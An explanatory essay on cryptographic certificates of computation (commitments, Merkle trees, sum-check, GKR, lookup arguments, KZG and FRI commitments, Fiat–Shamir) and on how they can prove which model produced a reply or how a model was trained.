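# Succinct proofs and proofs of training as evidence of what an AI computed

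## What a certificate of computation is

A certificate of computation is data that accompanies a result and lets an outsider check that a stated computation produced it. Such certificates are studied in verifiable computing, a field on the border of cryptography and complexity theory. The monograph *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* describes the field as the study of protocols that let a prover guarantee to a verifier that it performed a requested computation correctly. The verifier does far less work than the prover. It usually can't repeat the computation itself, because that would take too much computing power or require data that the prover keeps secret.

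Neural networks tend to raise both difficulties together. A customer who sends a question to a commercial language model can rarely tell from the reply alone which model wrote it. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a proposal for certifying the replies of commercial models, lists ways a provider could save money: switch to a smaller model when the servers are busy, round the model's numbers more coarsely than advertised, skip some of its layers, drop part of the prompt, or return a stored answer to a similar earlier question. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), in which the AI developer Anthropic presents a proof system named FlashProve, also covers a routing service that swaps in another model and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the customer. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026)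 notes a related problem for outside evaluators, who cannot confirm that the model they tested is the one the company now serves.

Claims about training are even harder to check. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observe in *zkLLMPoT* that when a developer announces a new model, the public may have only a descriptive document and an online interface. Developers have reasons to withhold the rest, since models can memorize and leak sensitive training examples. Even with full access, an auditor would pay about as much as the developer did to repeat the run.

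### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations whose constants, the *weights*, are learned in training, not set by a programmer. Large models have billions of weights. A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a *forward pass*, the computer turns the tokens into lists of numbers, passes these through a stack of layers that multiply them by the weights and apply a few simple nonlinear functions, and ends with a score for every token that could come next. A sampling rule then picks either the top-scoring token or a random one weighted by the scores. The draw only looks random, because the computer derives it from a starting number called the *seed*, and the same seed gives the same draw.

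The numbers a model computes between its first and last layers are called intermediate values, or activations. A full record of them, called a trace, is very large. In *Sable*, a proof system for models whose weights are public, Solberg (2026) counts about 600 billion numbers in the trace of one 16,384-token text through a model with 32 billion weights.

Training begins with initial weights, usually drawn at random from a seed, and improves them in small steps. For each step the computer takes a *batch* of training examples, runs the forward pass, and calculates a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next. It then works out the gradient, meaning how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and shifts the weights so as to lower the loss. Liang and colleagues write this *gradient step*, which I simplify only by dropping a marker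 for the tokens that count, as

θₜ₊₁ = Opt(θₜ, ∇L(θₜ; xₜ), ηₜ, sₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights at step t, xₜ for the batch, ηₜ for the step size and sₜ for some running averages that the update rule Opt keeps. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the weights at some step. The last checkpoint is the model that the developer releases.

### Four kinds of evidence

A provider's signed statement that it ran the right model adds little, as Song points out, because the provider is the party under suspicion. Solberg names four stronger kinds of evidence, which differ mainly in whom or what the verifier has to trust.

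Re-execution means running the computation again and comparing the results. The verifier has to trust whoever does this or, if it hires several parties, trust that at least one of them is honest. Re-running the work requires the weights, the seed and the whole prompt, including any part hidden from the customer. The customer of a closed model has only its own part of the prompt. The results can also differ when both runs are done honestly. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work, use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds at every operation, so the result can change with the software routine, the number of requests handled together and the order of the additions.

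Trusted hardware adds much less computational overhead. The processor isolates a program from the rest of the machine and signs a record of which code is running, which the verifier compares with published fingerprints of the code. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes this procedure. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey, puts the slowdown under 7% for a model with eight billion weights. But the verifier must trust the chip maker, and also whoever guards the machine room, because current servers are not designed to withstand an attacker with physical access. The survey adds that nothing in the protocol would stop a manufacturer who colluded with a spy agency from issuing valid signatures for a fake device. This risk is remote for someone buying chatbot replies but serious when one government is checking another.

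A statistical fingerprint is a compact summary of a model's activations. A verifier who has the model can check the fingerprint against activations it computes itself. One such scheme, *TOPLOC*, caught every changed model, prompt and number format in its tests, with no false alarms. These results cover only the substitutions tested, so a verifier who relies on them assumes that the scheme would also catch a cheat designed to evade it.

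Relying on a cryptographic proof means trusting mathematical hardness assumptions, for instance that nobody can find two inputs to a certain function with the same output, and trusting the software that implements the proof system. The trust in the software is substantial, since according to Pogorelec, the FlashProve team will not promise that its paper, its machine-checked protocol and its running code all agree. Anyone can check the proof at any later time without the weights. For a model with 400 billion weights and a request of 1,024 tokens, a FlashProve proof is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to check on ordinary processors, but producing it takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as serving the model normally.

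### The form of the claim

A proof system needs an exact claim, and cryptographers write it with a *relation* R, a test that takes two inputs and returns 1 or 0. The first input, x, is the *statement*, which both parties know. The second, w, is the *witness*, which only the prover needs to have. The claim is always:

there exists w such that R(x, w) = 1.

*(Defining) zero-knowledge proofs* uses a Sudoku example in which x is the puzzle, w is the filled-in grid, and R checks that the grid obeys the rules and agrees with the printed digits. ZKProof (2018), an effort to standardize zero-knowledge proofs, treats R as a set of permissible pairs (x, w), so a statement is the claim that the set contains a pair (x, w) for the given x.

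For a language model, let x consist of the prompt, the reply and a commitment to the weights (a short value that fixes them, explained below). Let w consist of the weights and all the intermediate values. The claim is that there exist weights and intermediate values such that the weights match the commitment, each intermediate value follows from earlier ones by the model's arithmetic, and the final values give this reply to this prompt. The weights alone would be enough as a witness, since the intermediate values follow from them, and Solberg defines the relation that way. Listing the intermediate values lets R test each small step separately.

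A certificate of training has the same form. The statement contains commitments to the initial weights, the data and the final weights, along with a description of the training procedure. The witness contains the data itself and every checkpoint between the initial and final weights.

A proof covers only what its designer wrote into R. Sable's relation, for example, includes a rule for when a reply may end. Without that rule, the first half of a correct reply would also satisfy the relation, so a server could cut its replies short and still prove them. Sable's statement also contains a random number chosen by the client, and the seed depends on that number, so the server cannot choose a seed to get a particular reply. The formula does not include the date, the machine or the number of times anyone ran the computation. These omissions matter when a certificate has to serve as evidence under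 an agreement.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single secret weight, and it replies 21 to the prompt 3. The claim "there exists a weight that turns 3 into 21" is true, since 7 does, but it isn't evidence of what the model computed, because every possible reply has a weight that would produce it. The claim becomes meaningful only when the prover has fixed the weight beforehand.

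A *commitment* is a short value that the prover publishes to fix the data. It is *binding* if the prover cannot later open it to different data, and *hiding* if outsiders learn nothing about the data from it. Cryptographers treat these as separate properties. The usual building block is a hash function H, which turns an input of any length into a short string, often 32 bytes, and for which nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same output.

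Hashing all the weights in one go would bind the prover, but anyone who wanted to check a single weight would then need every other weight too. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. Suppose the data come in four blocks, d₁ to d₄. The prover first hashes each block and then hashes the hashes in pairs:

- h₁ = H(d₁), h₂ = H(d₂), h₃ = H(d₃), h₄ = H(d₄)
- h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

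The prover publishes only the root. If the verifier later asks for the third block, the prover sends d₃ together with h₄ and h₁₂. The verifier computes h₃ from d₃, then h₃₄ from h₃ and h₄, then the root from h₁₂ and h₃₄, and compares it with the published root. If the prover sends a different block in place of d₃, the roots won't match unless two different inputs have the same hash at some level of the tree. Doubling the number of blocks adds one hash to the answer, so with a billion blocks the prover sends the block and 30 hashes, less than a kilobyte in all.

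A plain tree binds the prover to the data but does not reliably hide the data. If a block can take only a few values, an outsider can hash each one and see which matches. Song therefore has the prover mix a random string, a salt, into each leaf, along with the leaf's address in the tree. Sable uses a plain root because its models are public and anyone should be able to recompute the root from the published weights.

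A proof connects a reply to a root, but the verifier needs another source to connect the root to a model's name. Solberg uses a public registry for this and insists that the server never supply the reference values, since it could choose ones that suit it. The timing of the commitment also matters. In the protocol of Liang and colleagues, the auditor chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights, so the developer cannot tune the model to the test.

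### What the proof guarantees

A proof system must meet two requirements, which Thaler describes in *Verifiable Computing*. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the verifier, and *soundness* means that the verifier catches a lying prover with high probability. Textbook definitions require only that the verifier accept true statements at least two-thirds of the time and false ones at most one-third of the time, because repeating the protocol and taking the majority verdict can make both errors as small as desired. Practical designs set much stricter limits from the start. Song allows a chance of at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, that the verifier ever accepts a reply outside the protocol's stated tolerances during the life of the service, even if the provider can query the hash function 2⁶⁴ times in search of a lucky outcome.

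Soundness is *statistical* if it holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, and *computational* if it holds only against provers who cannot break some hardness assumption. Specialists call a certificate with statistical soundness a "proof" and one with computational soundness an "argument", though most writing on AI says "proof" for both. The short certificates in use are arguments, and not just for convenience. Complexity theorists have shown that substantially shorter proofs with statistical soundness, for claims of this general kind, would have consequences they consider very unlikely to be true.

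Plain soundness concerns only whether a witness exists, which is too weak a guarantee when commitments are hash-based. A model with 32 billion eight-bit weights has 2²⁵⁶ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, but a 32-byte root has only 2²⁵⁶ possible values. A given root therefore almost certainly matches an enormous number of other settings, and for almost any reply, some of those settings would produce it. Nobody could find them in practice, but because they exist, proving that a witness exists shows almost nothing, as with the one-weight model. A *proof of knowledge* solves this by showing that the prover actually has a witness. Formally, an efficient procedure, the extractor, must be able to recover a witness from any prover that convinces the verifier often enough. Song requires this stronger property because the claim there is that the provider holds a valid trace. A short argument of knowledge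 that needs no back-and-forth between the parties is called a *SNARK*, a succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge.

A proof has *zero knowledge* if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. This holds when a program without the witness, called the simulator, can produce transcripts that nobody can tell from real ones, because the verifier could then have produced for itself anything it learns from the real proof. People often confuse zero knowledge with shortness. Allen and colleagues remark that many blockchain systems with "zk" in their names prove facts about public transactions and use only the shortness. The difference matters for closed models because proofs without zero knowledge can leak the weights. Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and each shows the verifier a small random sample of encoded weights. Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough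 to reconstruct the entire model.

If hidden activations affect whether an honest provider can produce a zero-knowledge proof, each failure to produce one gives the client a little information about those activations. Song shows that any such failure rate above zero lets a client learn something after enough queries, so secrecy in this setting depends partly on completeness.

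## How a short proof can check a long computation

A verifier who can't compute the relation R gains little from spot-checking single steps. If a prover alters one of a trillion multiplications, a verifier who repeats a thousand of them at random has a one-in-a-billion chance of noticing. Proof systems solve this by encoding the computation so that one wrong value makes almost the entire encoding wrong. A few random checks are then enough to detect the error.

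The prover and verifier rewrite the computation as polynomial equations and test those equations at random points. The prover commits to its private data so that the verifier never has to read it, and hashes replace the messages the verifier would otherwise send.

### Arithmetic that wraps around

Proof systems calculate in a *finite field*, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply, and divide by anything except zero. The simplest kind consists of the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, where p is prime and every result is reduced to its remainder after division by p. When p is 97, for example, 100 becomes 3. Dividing by 5 is then the same as multiplying by 39, because 5 × 39 = 195, which leaves remainder 1.

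The security of everything below comes from the fact that a nonzero polynomial of degree d in one variable has at most d zeros. Two different polynomials of degree at most d therefore agree at no more than d points, since their difference is zero wherever they agree. If the verifier draws a point at random from a field F with |F| elements, the two agree there with probability at most d/|F|. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma gives the same bound for polynomials in several variables, with d as the total degree. Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, point out that ordinary decimal arithmetic offers no such guarantee. There, a nonzero polynomial can be tiny at a random point, and a dishonest prover can hide errors within whatever tolerance the verifier allows for rounding.

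The computation is written as a *circuit*, a network of gates that each add or multiply two numbers. Most of a neural network already has this form. Logic can be translated too. For example, if y and z are bits, "y and z" is yz, "not y" is 1 − y, and "y or z" is y + z − yz. If the prover supplies a number b and claims it is a bit, the equation b² − b = 0 checks this, because only 0 and 1 satisfy it. The Cook–Levin theorem, which *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) includes among the field's foundations, implies that any claim with an efficiently checkable witness can be turned into a question about whether some circuit has an input that satisfies it.

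This translation can let wrong answers through, though, because values wrap around. Modulo 97, the numbers 50 and 147 are the same, so a prover could report 147 where the true answer is 50 and still satisfy every equation. Designers therefore have to add a proof that each value stays within its proper range. In Sable, Solberg uses a prime just above two billion, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can reach a quarter of that.

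### Stretching a list into a polynomial

Take a list of 2ᵛ numbers and label each position with v bits. The list is now a function f that takes v bits and returns a number. Its *multilinear extension* is the one polynomial that agrees with f on every label and has degree at most 1 in each variable:

f(r₁, …, rᵥ) = Σ f(b) · ∏ⱼ (bⱼrⱼ + (1 − bⱼ)(1 − rⱼ)), summed over all labels b = (b₁, …, bᵥ).

The product equals 1 when r is the label b and 0 when r is any other label, so at each label the formula gives the matching entry of the list. The formula also works when the coordinates of r are any elements of the field, not only bits.

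A small matrix shows the effect. Let C have the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with x as the bit for the row and y as the bit for the column. Its extension is

c(x, y) = 19(1−x)(1−y) + 22(1−x)y + 43x(1−y) + 50xy = 19 + 24x + 3y + 4xy.

At (0, 1) the polynomial gives 22, the matrix entry at that position. At (2, 3), which corresponds to no entry of the matrix, it gives 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100, or 3 modulo 97. If the entry 50 is changed to 51, the new polynomial exceeds the old one by xy, which is nonzero unless x or y is zero, so the two differ at 9,216 of the 9,409 possible points. An error in one of the four entries therefore changes 98% of the encoding, and in a larger field the share is closer to 100%.

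### The sum-check protocol

The protocol that does most of the work in current provers goes back to Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, who published it in 1992. It concerns a polynomial g in v variables and the claim that

H = Σ g(b₁, …, bᵥ), summed over all ways of setting the v variables to 0 or 1.

The sum has 2ᵛ terms, too many for the verifier to add up. With sum-check, the verifier evaluates g only once, at a random point, after v short rounds. Let d be the highest degree that any single variable has in g.

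1. The prover states H and sends a polynomial s₁(X) in one variable. It claims that s₁(X) is the sum of g(X, b₂, …, bᵥ) over all settings of the remaining bits. The verifier checks that s₁ has degree at most d and that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = H, then sends back a random field element r₁.
2. In each later round j, the prover sends sⱼ(X), which it claims is the sum of g(r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁, X, bⱼ₊₁, …, bᵥ) over the bits still open. The verifier checks the degree and checks that sⱼ(0) + sⱼ(1) = sⱼ₋₁(rⱼ₋₁), then sends a random rⱼ.
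3. After round v, the verifier computes g(r₁, …, rᵥ) and accepts if the result equals sᵥ(rᵥ).

*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* works through the example g = 2x₁³ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, whose values sum to 12 over the eight inputs where each variable is 0 or 1. An honest prover sends s₁(X) = 8X³ + 2X + 1, and the verifier checks that s₁(0) + s₁(1) = 1 + 11 = 12. If the verifier then draws r₁ = 2, the prover must justify s₁(2) = 69. It sends s₂(X) = 34 + X, which passes because 34 + 35 = 69. With r₂ = 3 the claim becomes 37, and the prover sends s₃(X) = 16 + 5X, which passes because 16 + 21 = 37. With r₃ = 6 the claim becomes 46. The verifier computes g(2, 3, 6) = 16 + 12 + 18 = 46 and accepts. All the checked values are below 97, so the same run is valid modulo 97.

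A prover that starts from a false H can't send the true s₁, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to the true sum. It has to send some other polynomial of degree at most d, which agrees with the true s₁ at the random point r₁ with probability at most d/|F|. If they disagree, the prover enters the next round with another false claim. The prover can succeed only if the polynomials agree at the random point in at least one of the v rounds, so the soundness error is at most vd/|F|. For 40 variables, which cover about a trillion terms, with degree 3 and a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, the error is below 2⁻¹²¹. This bound relies only on counting zeros, so it holds against a prover with unlimited computing power.

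The number of terms left to sum halves every round, so for the polynomials used in practice, the prover's total work stays proportional to 2ᵛ, the work of computing the sum directly.

### Checking a matrix product

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a neural network, and sum-check handles it very well. Let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product is the matrix C above. The extensions of A and B are a(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y and b(x, y) = 5 + 2x + y. The rule for multiplying matrices carries over to the extensions:

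c(x, y) = Σ a(x, z) · b(z, y), summed over z = 0 and z = 1.

Both sides have degree at most 1 in x and in y, and they agree on all four entries. Only one polynomial of that degree takes those four values, so the two sides agree everywhere.

The prover sends C, and the verifier draws the random point (2, 3). The verifier computes c(2, 3) = 100, which is 3 modulo 97, and now wants to be sure that the sum over z also comes to 3. There is one variable, so sum-check takes one round. The honest prover sends

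s(X) = a(2, X) · b(X, 3) = (5 + X)(8 + 2X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².

The values of s at 0 and 1 are 40 and 60, which add up to 100, or 3 again modulo 97. Suppose the verifier's challenge is 10. Then s(10) = 15 × 28 = 420, or 32 modulo 97. The verifier computes a(2, 10) = 15 and b(10, 3) = 28 from the input matrices, gets the same product, and accepts.

Suppose the prover reports 51 instead of 50. The verifier evaluates the false matrix at (2, 3) and gets 106, or 9 modulo 97. The prover now needs a polynomial of degree at most 2 whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 9. The true s fails this check because its values add up to 3. One of the prover's best options is 46 + 11X + 3X², which passes with values 46 and 60. It exceeds the true polynomial by (X − 1)(X − 6), so the two agree only when the challenge is 1 or 6. For a challenge of 10, the false polynomial gives 68 but the verifier computes 32. No other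 choice does better, because two different quadratics can't agree at three points, so the prover avoids detection for at most 2 of the 97 challenges. The verifier would also have accepted the false matrix if its first point had been one of the 193 where the extensions of the true and false matrices agree. The total probability of accepting the false matrix is therefore at most 4/97, which becomes negligible in a field of realistic size.

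For n × n matrices, z has log₂ n bits and the protocol takes about that many rounds. In timings from *Lecture 5*, a set of teaching slides on the protocol, multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices took 2.17 seconds. The proof took the prover another 0.03 seconds, the verifier spent 0.09 seconds, and the two exchanged 264 bytes of messages. At 2,048 × 2,048, the multiplication took 18.23 seconds and the prover's extra work took 0.13 seconds. The gap widens with size because ordinary multiplication takes n³ steps and the proof adds only about n².

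An older test, which Freivalds described in the 1970s, needs no proof. To check that AB = C, the verifier picks a random vector x and compares A(Bx) with Cx, which takes about n² steps. But the verifier must have all of C, and in a neural network these products are intermediate values that nobody wants to transmit. Sum-check can confirm a single value of c without anyone sending the matrix.

### From one layer to a whole network

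In 2008 Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published a protocol, known as *GKR*, that starts with a claim about a circuit's output and moves it back one layer at a time until it concerns only the input. Number the layers from 0 (the output) to D (the input), and let Wᵢ be the multilinear extension of the values in layer i. Every gate in layer i adds or multiplies two values from layer i + 1, so

Wᵢ(z) = Σ [addᵢ(z, b, c) · (Wᵢ₊₁(b) + Wᵢ₊₁(c)) + multᵢ(z, b, c) · Wᵢ₊₁(b) · Wᵢ₊₁(c)],

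summed over all pairs of labels b and c in layer i + 1. The function addᵢ extends a table that has a 1 wherever gate z adds the values at b and c, and a 0 elsewhere. The function multᵢ does the same for multiplication. Both depend on the wiring alone, never on the data.

The protocol then goes as follows.

1. The prover states the output. The verifier picks a random point r₀ and evaluates the extension of the stated output there, which gives a claim of the form W₀(r₀) = m₀.
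2. The two run sum-check on the formula above. For its last step the verifier needs W₁ at two random points, which it can't compute, so the prover supplies both values.
3. To avoid doubling the number of claims at every layer, the verifier merges the two. It draws a line through both points, and the prover sends a one-variable polynomial that should equal W₁ along the line. The verifier checks it against the two supplied values and picks a random point r₁ on the line. One claim remains, W₁(r₁) = m₁.
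4. They repeat this for each layer. At layer D the verifier computes the value from the input and compares.

If S is the number of gates, the messages and the verifier's work on them grow with D · log S, and the soundness error is proportional to D · log S / |F|. The prover doesn't have to send the intermediate values, apart from a few evaluations per layer. In each layer, the verifier checks the extension at a random point. This point nearly always lies away from the gates' labels, in the part of the extension where an error in any gate shows. Checking a random gate in each layer instead would miss a single altered value almost every time.

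GKR works best when a circuit is wide and shallow and the verifier can evaluate addᵢ and multᵢ quickly, which requires regular wiring. Neural networks meet both conditions. A model may perform billions of multiplications in a layer but has a modest number of layers, matrix products follow a fixed pattern, and the network treats every token the same way. A prover can also skip the gate-by-gate treatment of a matrix product and use the protocol of the last section directly. This reduces a claim about a layer's output to a claim about the weight matrix at one point and a claim about the layer's input at another. That input is the previous layer's output, so the process repeats there. In Sable, it runs from the reply back to the table that first turns tokens into numbers. The prover makes two passes over the model to do this and never holds more than one layer's values in memory.

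### Lookups for everything that isn't arithmetic

Rounding is not an addition or a multiplication, and neither is softmax, the function that turns a list of scores into probabilities. A circuit can handle such functions by splitting each number into bits, but a 24-bit value then requires 24 extra numbers, each with its own equation b² − b = 0. A *lookup argument* instead uses a table that lists every permitted input with its output. Both parties agree on the table, and the prover shows that every pair it used appears there.

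The technique began with a protocol called Plookup in 2020. The version that Sable uses, LogUp, dates from 2022. Let a₁, …, a_N be the values the prover looked up and t₁, …, t_M the entries of the table, and let mⱼ be the number of times entry tⱼ was needed. The prover commits to these counts, the verifier picks a random α, and the prover shows that

Σᵢ 1/(α − aᵢ) = Σⱼ mⱼ/(α − tⱼ).

Suppose the table holds 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looked up 2, 2 and 3. Both sides equal 2/(α − 2) + 1/(α − 3). If the prover had used the value 5, the left side would contain 1/(α − 5), which no choice of counts could produce on the right, so the two sides would agree only for a few choices of α. For a table of pairs, the verifier sends another random number β and the prover treats (x, y) as the single number x + βy. Adding fractions two at a time is a layered circuit, so GKR can prove both sums without the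 prover committing to any of the fractions.

Wraparound can also hide illegal lookups. If a prover looked up the same illegal value a exactly p times, those lookups would add p/(α − a) to the left side, which is zero modulo p. Language models need enough lookups for this to be possible. Solberg counts about 700 billion for one text of 16,384 tokens, while the prime is about two billion. Sable therefore splits the lookups into batches of at most 2³⁰ and gives each batch its own counts.

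### Committing to a polynomial

In each of these protocols, the verifier needs one or a few values of a polynomial that encodes the prover's private data. The prover supplies them using a *polynomial commitment*. It first sends a short value that fixes a polynomial f. Later the verifier picks a point r, and the prover returns f(r) with a short proof that the value is correct. The prover can't choose f to suit r, because it commits to f before it learns r.

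A Merkle tree over the data isn't enough, because it lets the prover open individual entries, while f(r) depends on all of them. A tree of every value of f over the entire field would need far too many leaves, and the verifier couldn't be sure the leaves came from a polynomial at all.

*Hash-based* schemes solve both problems. The prover treats n numbers as the coefficients of a polynomial f in one variable, evaluates f at, say, 2n points and puts the results in a Merkle tree. Two different polynomials of this size agree at fewer than half of the points, so a prover can't switch between them by changing a few leaves. To show that the leaves come from such a polynomial, the prover repeatedly folds it in half. It splits f into its even and odd powers, f(X) = e(X²) + X · o(X²), receives a random β, and commits to the shorter polynomial e + β · o. With f = 3 + 5X + 2X² + 7X³ and β = 10, the folded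 polynomial is 53 + 72X. After log₂ n folds only a constant is left, which the prover sends directly to the verifier. The verifier then samples positions and uses the values f(x) and f(−x) to check that each fold follows from the one before.

FRI, a 2018 protocol, works this way. BaseFold, which Sable uses, runs a sum-check alongside the folds, so the same procedure also establishes the value at r. Every sampled position requires Merkle paths, and the sampling has to be repeated until the chance of accepting a false proof is small enough. This repetition is the main reason hash-based proofs are long.

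*Pairing-based* schemes use elliptic curves, and the standard one is KZG, named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. Write [s] for an encoding of the number s on the curve. Anyone can add encodings, but nobody knows a practical way to get s back from [s]. Before anyone proves anything, someone picks a secret number τ and publishes [1], [τ], [τ²] and so on. The prover can then compute [f(τ)] from its coefficients without knowing τ, and this single encoding, typically 48 bytes, is the commitment. To show that f(r) = v, the prover uses the fact that f(X) − v is divisible by X − r exactly when f(r) = v. It divides, gets a quotient q, and sends [q(τ)]. A *pairing* is an operation that lets the verifier check one multiplication between encoded numbers, here

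f(τ) − v = q(τ) · (τ − r).

The opening proof is again one encoding, however large f is. But anyone who knows τ can pick a false v, solve this equation for q(τ), and open the commitment to that v. So somebody has to generate τ and then destroy it, a procedure called a *trusted setup*. In practice a group usually generates τ jointly, so that a forger would need every member's share.

Either kind of commitment adds a hardness assumption to a protocol that had none, so the protocol becomes an argument rather than a proof in the strict sense.

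### Removing the conversation

In the protocol described so far, the verifier has to be present to ask its random questions, and the transcript can't convince a third party afterwards, because the prover and verifier could have arranged it. The *Fiat–Shamir transformation*, published in 1986, removes both limits. Whenever the protocol calls for a random challenge, the prover hashes everything sent so far and uses the result as the challenge. The certificate is the list of the prover's messages, and anyone can recompute the hashes and run the verifier's checks.

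Whether this is safe depends on what the hash covers. If the challenge came from hashing only the round number, the prover could compute it in advance. In the matrix example, if the challenge were 6, the prover could send 46 + 11X + 3X² and get its false claim accepted. When the hash covers the polynomial, changing the polynomial changes the challenge, so the prover can no longer fit one to the other. The hash must also cover the statement, or the prover could adjust the statement at the end.

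The prover can still try to cheat by making many attempts in private. In the example, it can choose among 9,409 quadratics that pass the first check and hash one after another until the challenge lands on a point where the false quadratic equals the true one. If each false quadratic has two such points, this takes about 49 attempts on average. In a live conversation, the prover gets only one attempt, and the verifier notices if it fails. An error of 2⁻⁴⁰ is therefore acceptable in a live conversation but weak in a certificate, since a single GPU can compute a trillion hashes within an hour. *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* cites the usual recommendation that a forgery should take at least 2¹⁰⁰ or 2¹²⁸ steps of work. Some systems also increase the work each attempt requires. Sable's prover must solve a hash puzzle that takes about a billion tries before it learns which positions it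 has to open, and Solberg puts the error at 2⁻¹⁰³ with the puzzle included. The security argument assumes that the hash function is perfectly random, and this idealization becomes more of a concern as provers grow stronger.

### Two families of SNARK

The idea of a short certificate for any computation is older than most of these tools. Around 1990 complexity theorists discovered how to rewrite a proof in a longer form, called a *probabilistically checkable proof*, that a verifier can check by reading only a few randomly chosen symbols. In 1992 Kilian turned this into a four-message protocol in which the prover writes out the long proof, sends only its Merkle root, and opens the few positions that the verifier asks for. Micali then used the Fiat–Shamir transformation to reduce the protocol to one short message that anyone could check. Later work showed that the result is also a proof of knowledge,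 which makes it a SNARK in the modern sense.

*Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* estimates that early implementations of the theory would have taken a prover trillions of years even on very short computations. Much of the progress since has come from letting the prover commit to several shorter strings in turn, with a random challenge between them, before hashing removes the interaction. Most modern systems combine an interactive protocol about polynomials with a polynomial commitment, then apply Fiat–Shamir. The choice of commitment largely determines the resources the certificate requires and whom its users have to trust.

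| Family | Proof size | Trusted setup | Main burden on the prover | Effect of a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairings, with a setup for each circuit (Groth's 2016 system) | About 200 bytes | A new one for every circuit | Elliptic-curve operations | Breaks it |
| Pairings, with a universal setup (PlonK, Marlin) | Under a kilobyte | One, for all circuits up to a chosen size | More elliptic-curve operations than Groth's | Breaks it |
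| Hashes (FRI, BaseFold) | From about 100 kilobytes to over 100 megabytes | None | Encoding and hashing the data | No known attack breaks it |

Pairings give the smallest proofs, but they require a field whose elements are usually around 255 bits long, so each multiplication takes many machine instructions. Hash functions work on any data, so a designer using them can pick a field whose elements fit in 31 bits. Provers based on FRI have moved to such fields for speed. A field of two billion elements makes vd/|F| too large, so designers keep the data in the small field and draw the verifier's challenges from a larger field built on top of it, which in Sable has about 2¹²⁴ elements. Thaler's *The Sum-Check Protocol over Fields of Small Characteristic* describes how to arrange sum-check so that most of the prover's multiplications stay in the small field, though the total number goes up. It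 also notes that sum-check underlies the SNARKs with the fastest known provers.

Large fields make wraparound less of a concern in neural networks, because one element can hold any value that comes up. The earlier language-model provers zkLLM and zkGPT used large fields. Sable uses a smaller field, which requires extra range checks, and its proof for a text of 4,096 tokens is about 135 megabytes. An auditor can tolerate a proof of that size, but someone reading a reply on a phone can't. One remedy is to write a second, shorter proof that the verifier would have accepted the long one. This technique, called recursion, matters even more for training.

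### Virtual machines

Writing a circuit by hand for every program is slow and error-prone. A *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, or zkVM, avoids this by using one proof system for every program compiled to a simple instruction set, often the open standard RISC-V. It proves statements of the form "this program, run on this input, produced this output". Despite the name, a zkVM need not hide anything about the computation. A developer writes the program in an ordinary language and compiles it. The prover runs it and records the machine's registers and memory accesses at every step. The prover then proves that each step follows from the one before by the rules of the instruction set, and that every read from memory returns the value last written to that address. The verifier needs only a fingerprint of the program, the public input and output, and the proof. One family of designs, which includes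 Jolt, handles the instructions largely through lookups in very large structured tables.

A zkVM's generality adds proving work, and it adds the most for the kind of computation neural networks do. Multiplying two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices in the ordinary way takes more than a billion multiplications, and a zkVM has to account for each of them as a step of the machine, together with the instructions that fetch and store the numbers. The matrix protocol adds work proportional to the million or so entries of each matrix and doesn't check the multiplications individually. FlashProve and Sable are therefore built around the arithmetic of particular kinds of language model. A zkVM is better suited to the ordinary software around a model, such as a program that scores its answers on a test.

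## What the guarantee rests on when the prover is much stronger

Sum-check's error bound comes from counting the zeros of a polynomial, so it holds however powerful the prover is. Practical certificates also rely on short commitments and on challenges that come from a hash function, whose security does not hold against every prover. A company, state or AI system that found a weakness in either could certify a false claim.

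### Protocols that hold against any prover

The interactive forms of sum-check and GKR are statistically sound as long as the verifier keeps each random challenge secret until the prover has sent the message that the challenge tests. If the verifier draws the challenges from a software generator, a strong prover might work out the seed and predict them. Physical randomness, such as dice or electronic noise, avoids this.

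At the end of the protocol, the verifier must also evaluate the input's extension on its own. For a language model, the input includes the weights, so only a verifier who has them can do this. The verifier does roughly one multiplication per weight, while an ordinary dense model uses each weight once per token. For a text of 4,096 tokens, checking the matrix products this way takes thousands of times fewer multiplications than running the model.

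If the weights are secret, the prover has to commit to them, and the guarantee becomes computational, because many weight settings share the same short root. A commitment can bind even an unlimited prover, but only if it is at least as long as the data. Rounding usually requires commitments too, because provers usually handle it with lookups and commit to the extra values these need. Sable commits to its whole trace. Without commitments, the prover would have to send those values in full, or the designer would have to build the rounding from gates that work on single bits, which makes the circuit much larger.

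Besides requiring both parties to be present, interaction can make it hard to convince many verifiers. Ngo and Kim (2026), in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, point out that in proofs about machine learning each new verifier sends new challenges, which may force the prover to repeat the original computation. A developer may agree to do this only once, or not at all. If it agrees once, everyone else has to trust the verifier who took part. That could be acceptable to two governments with a few inspectors each, but not to a million customers.

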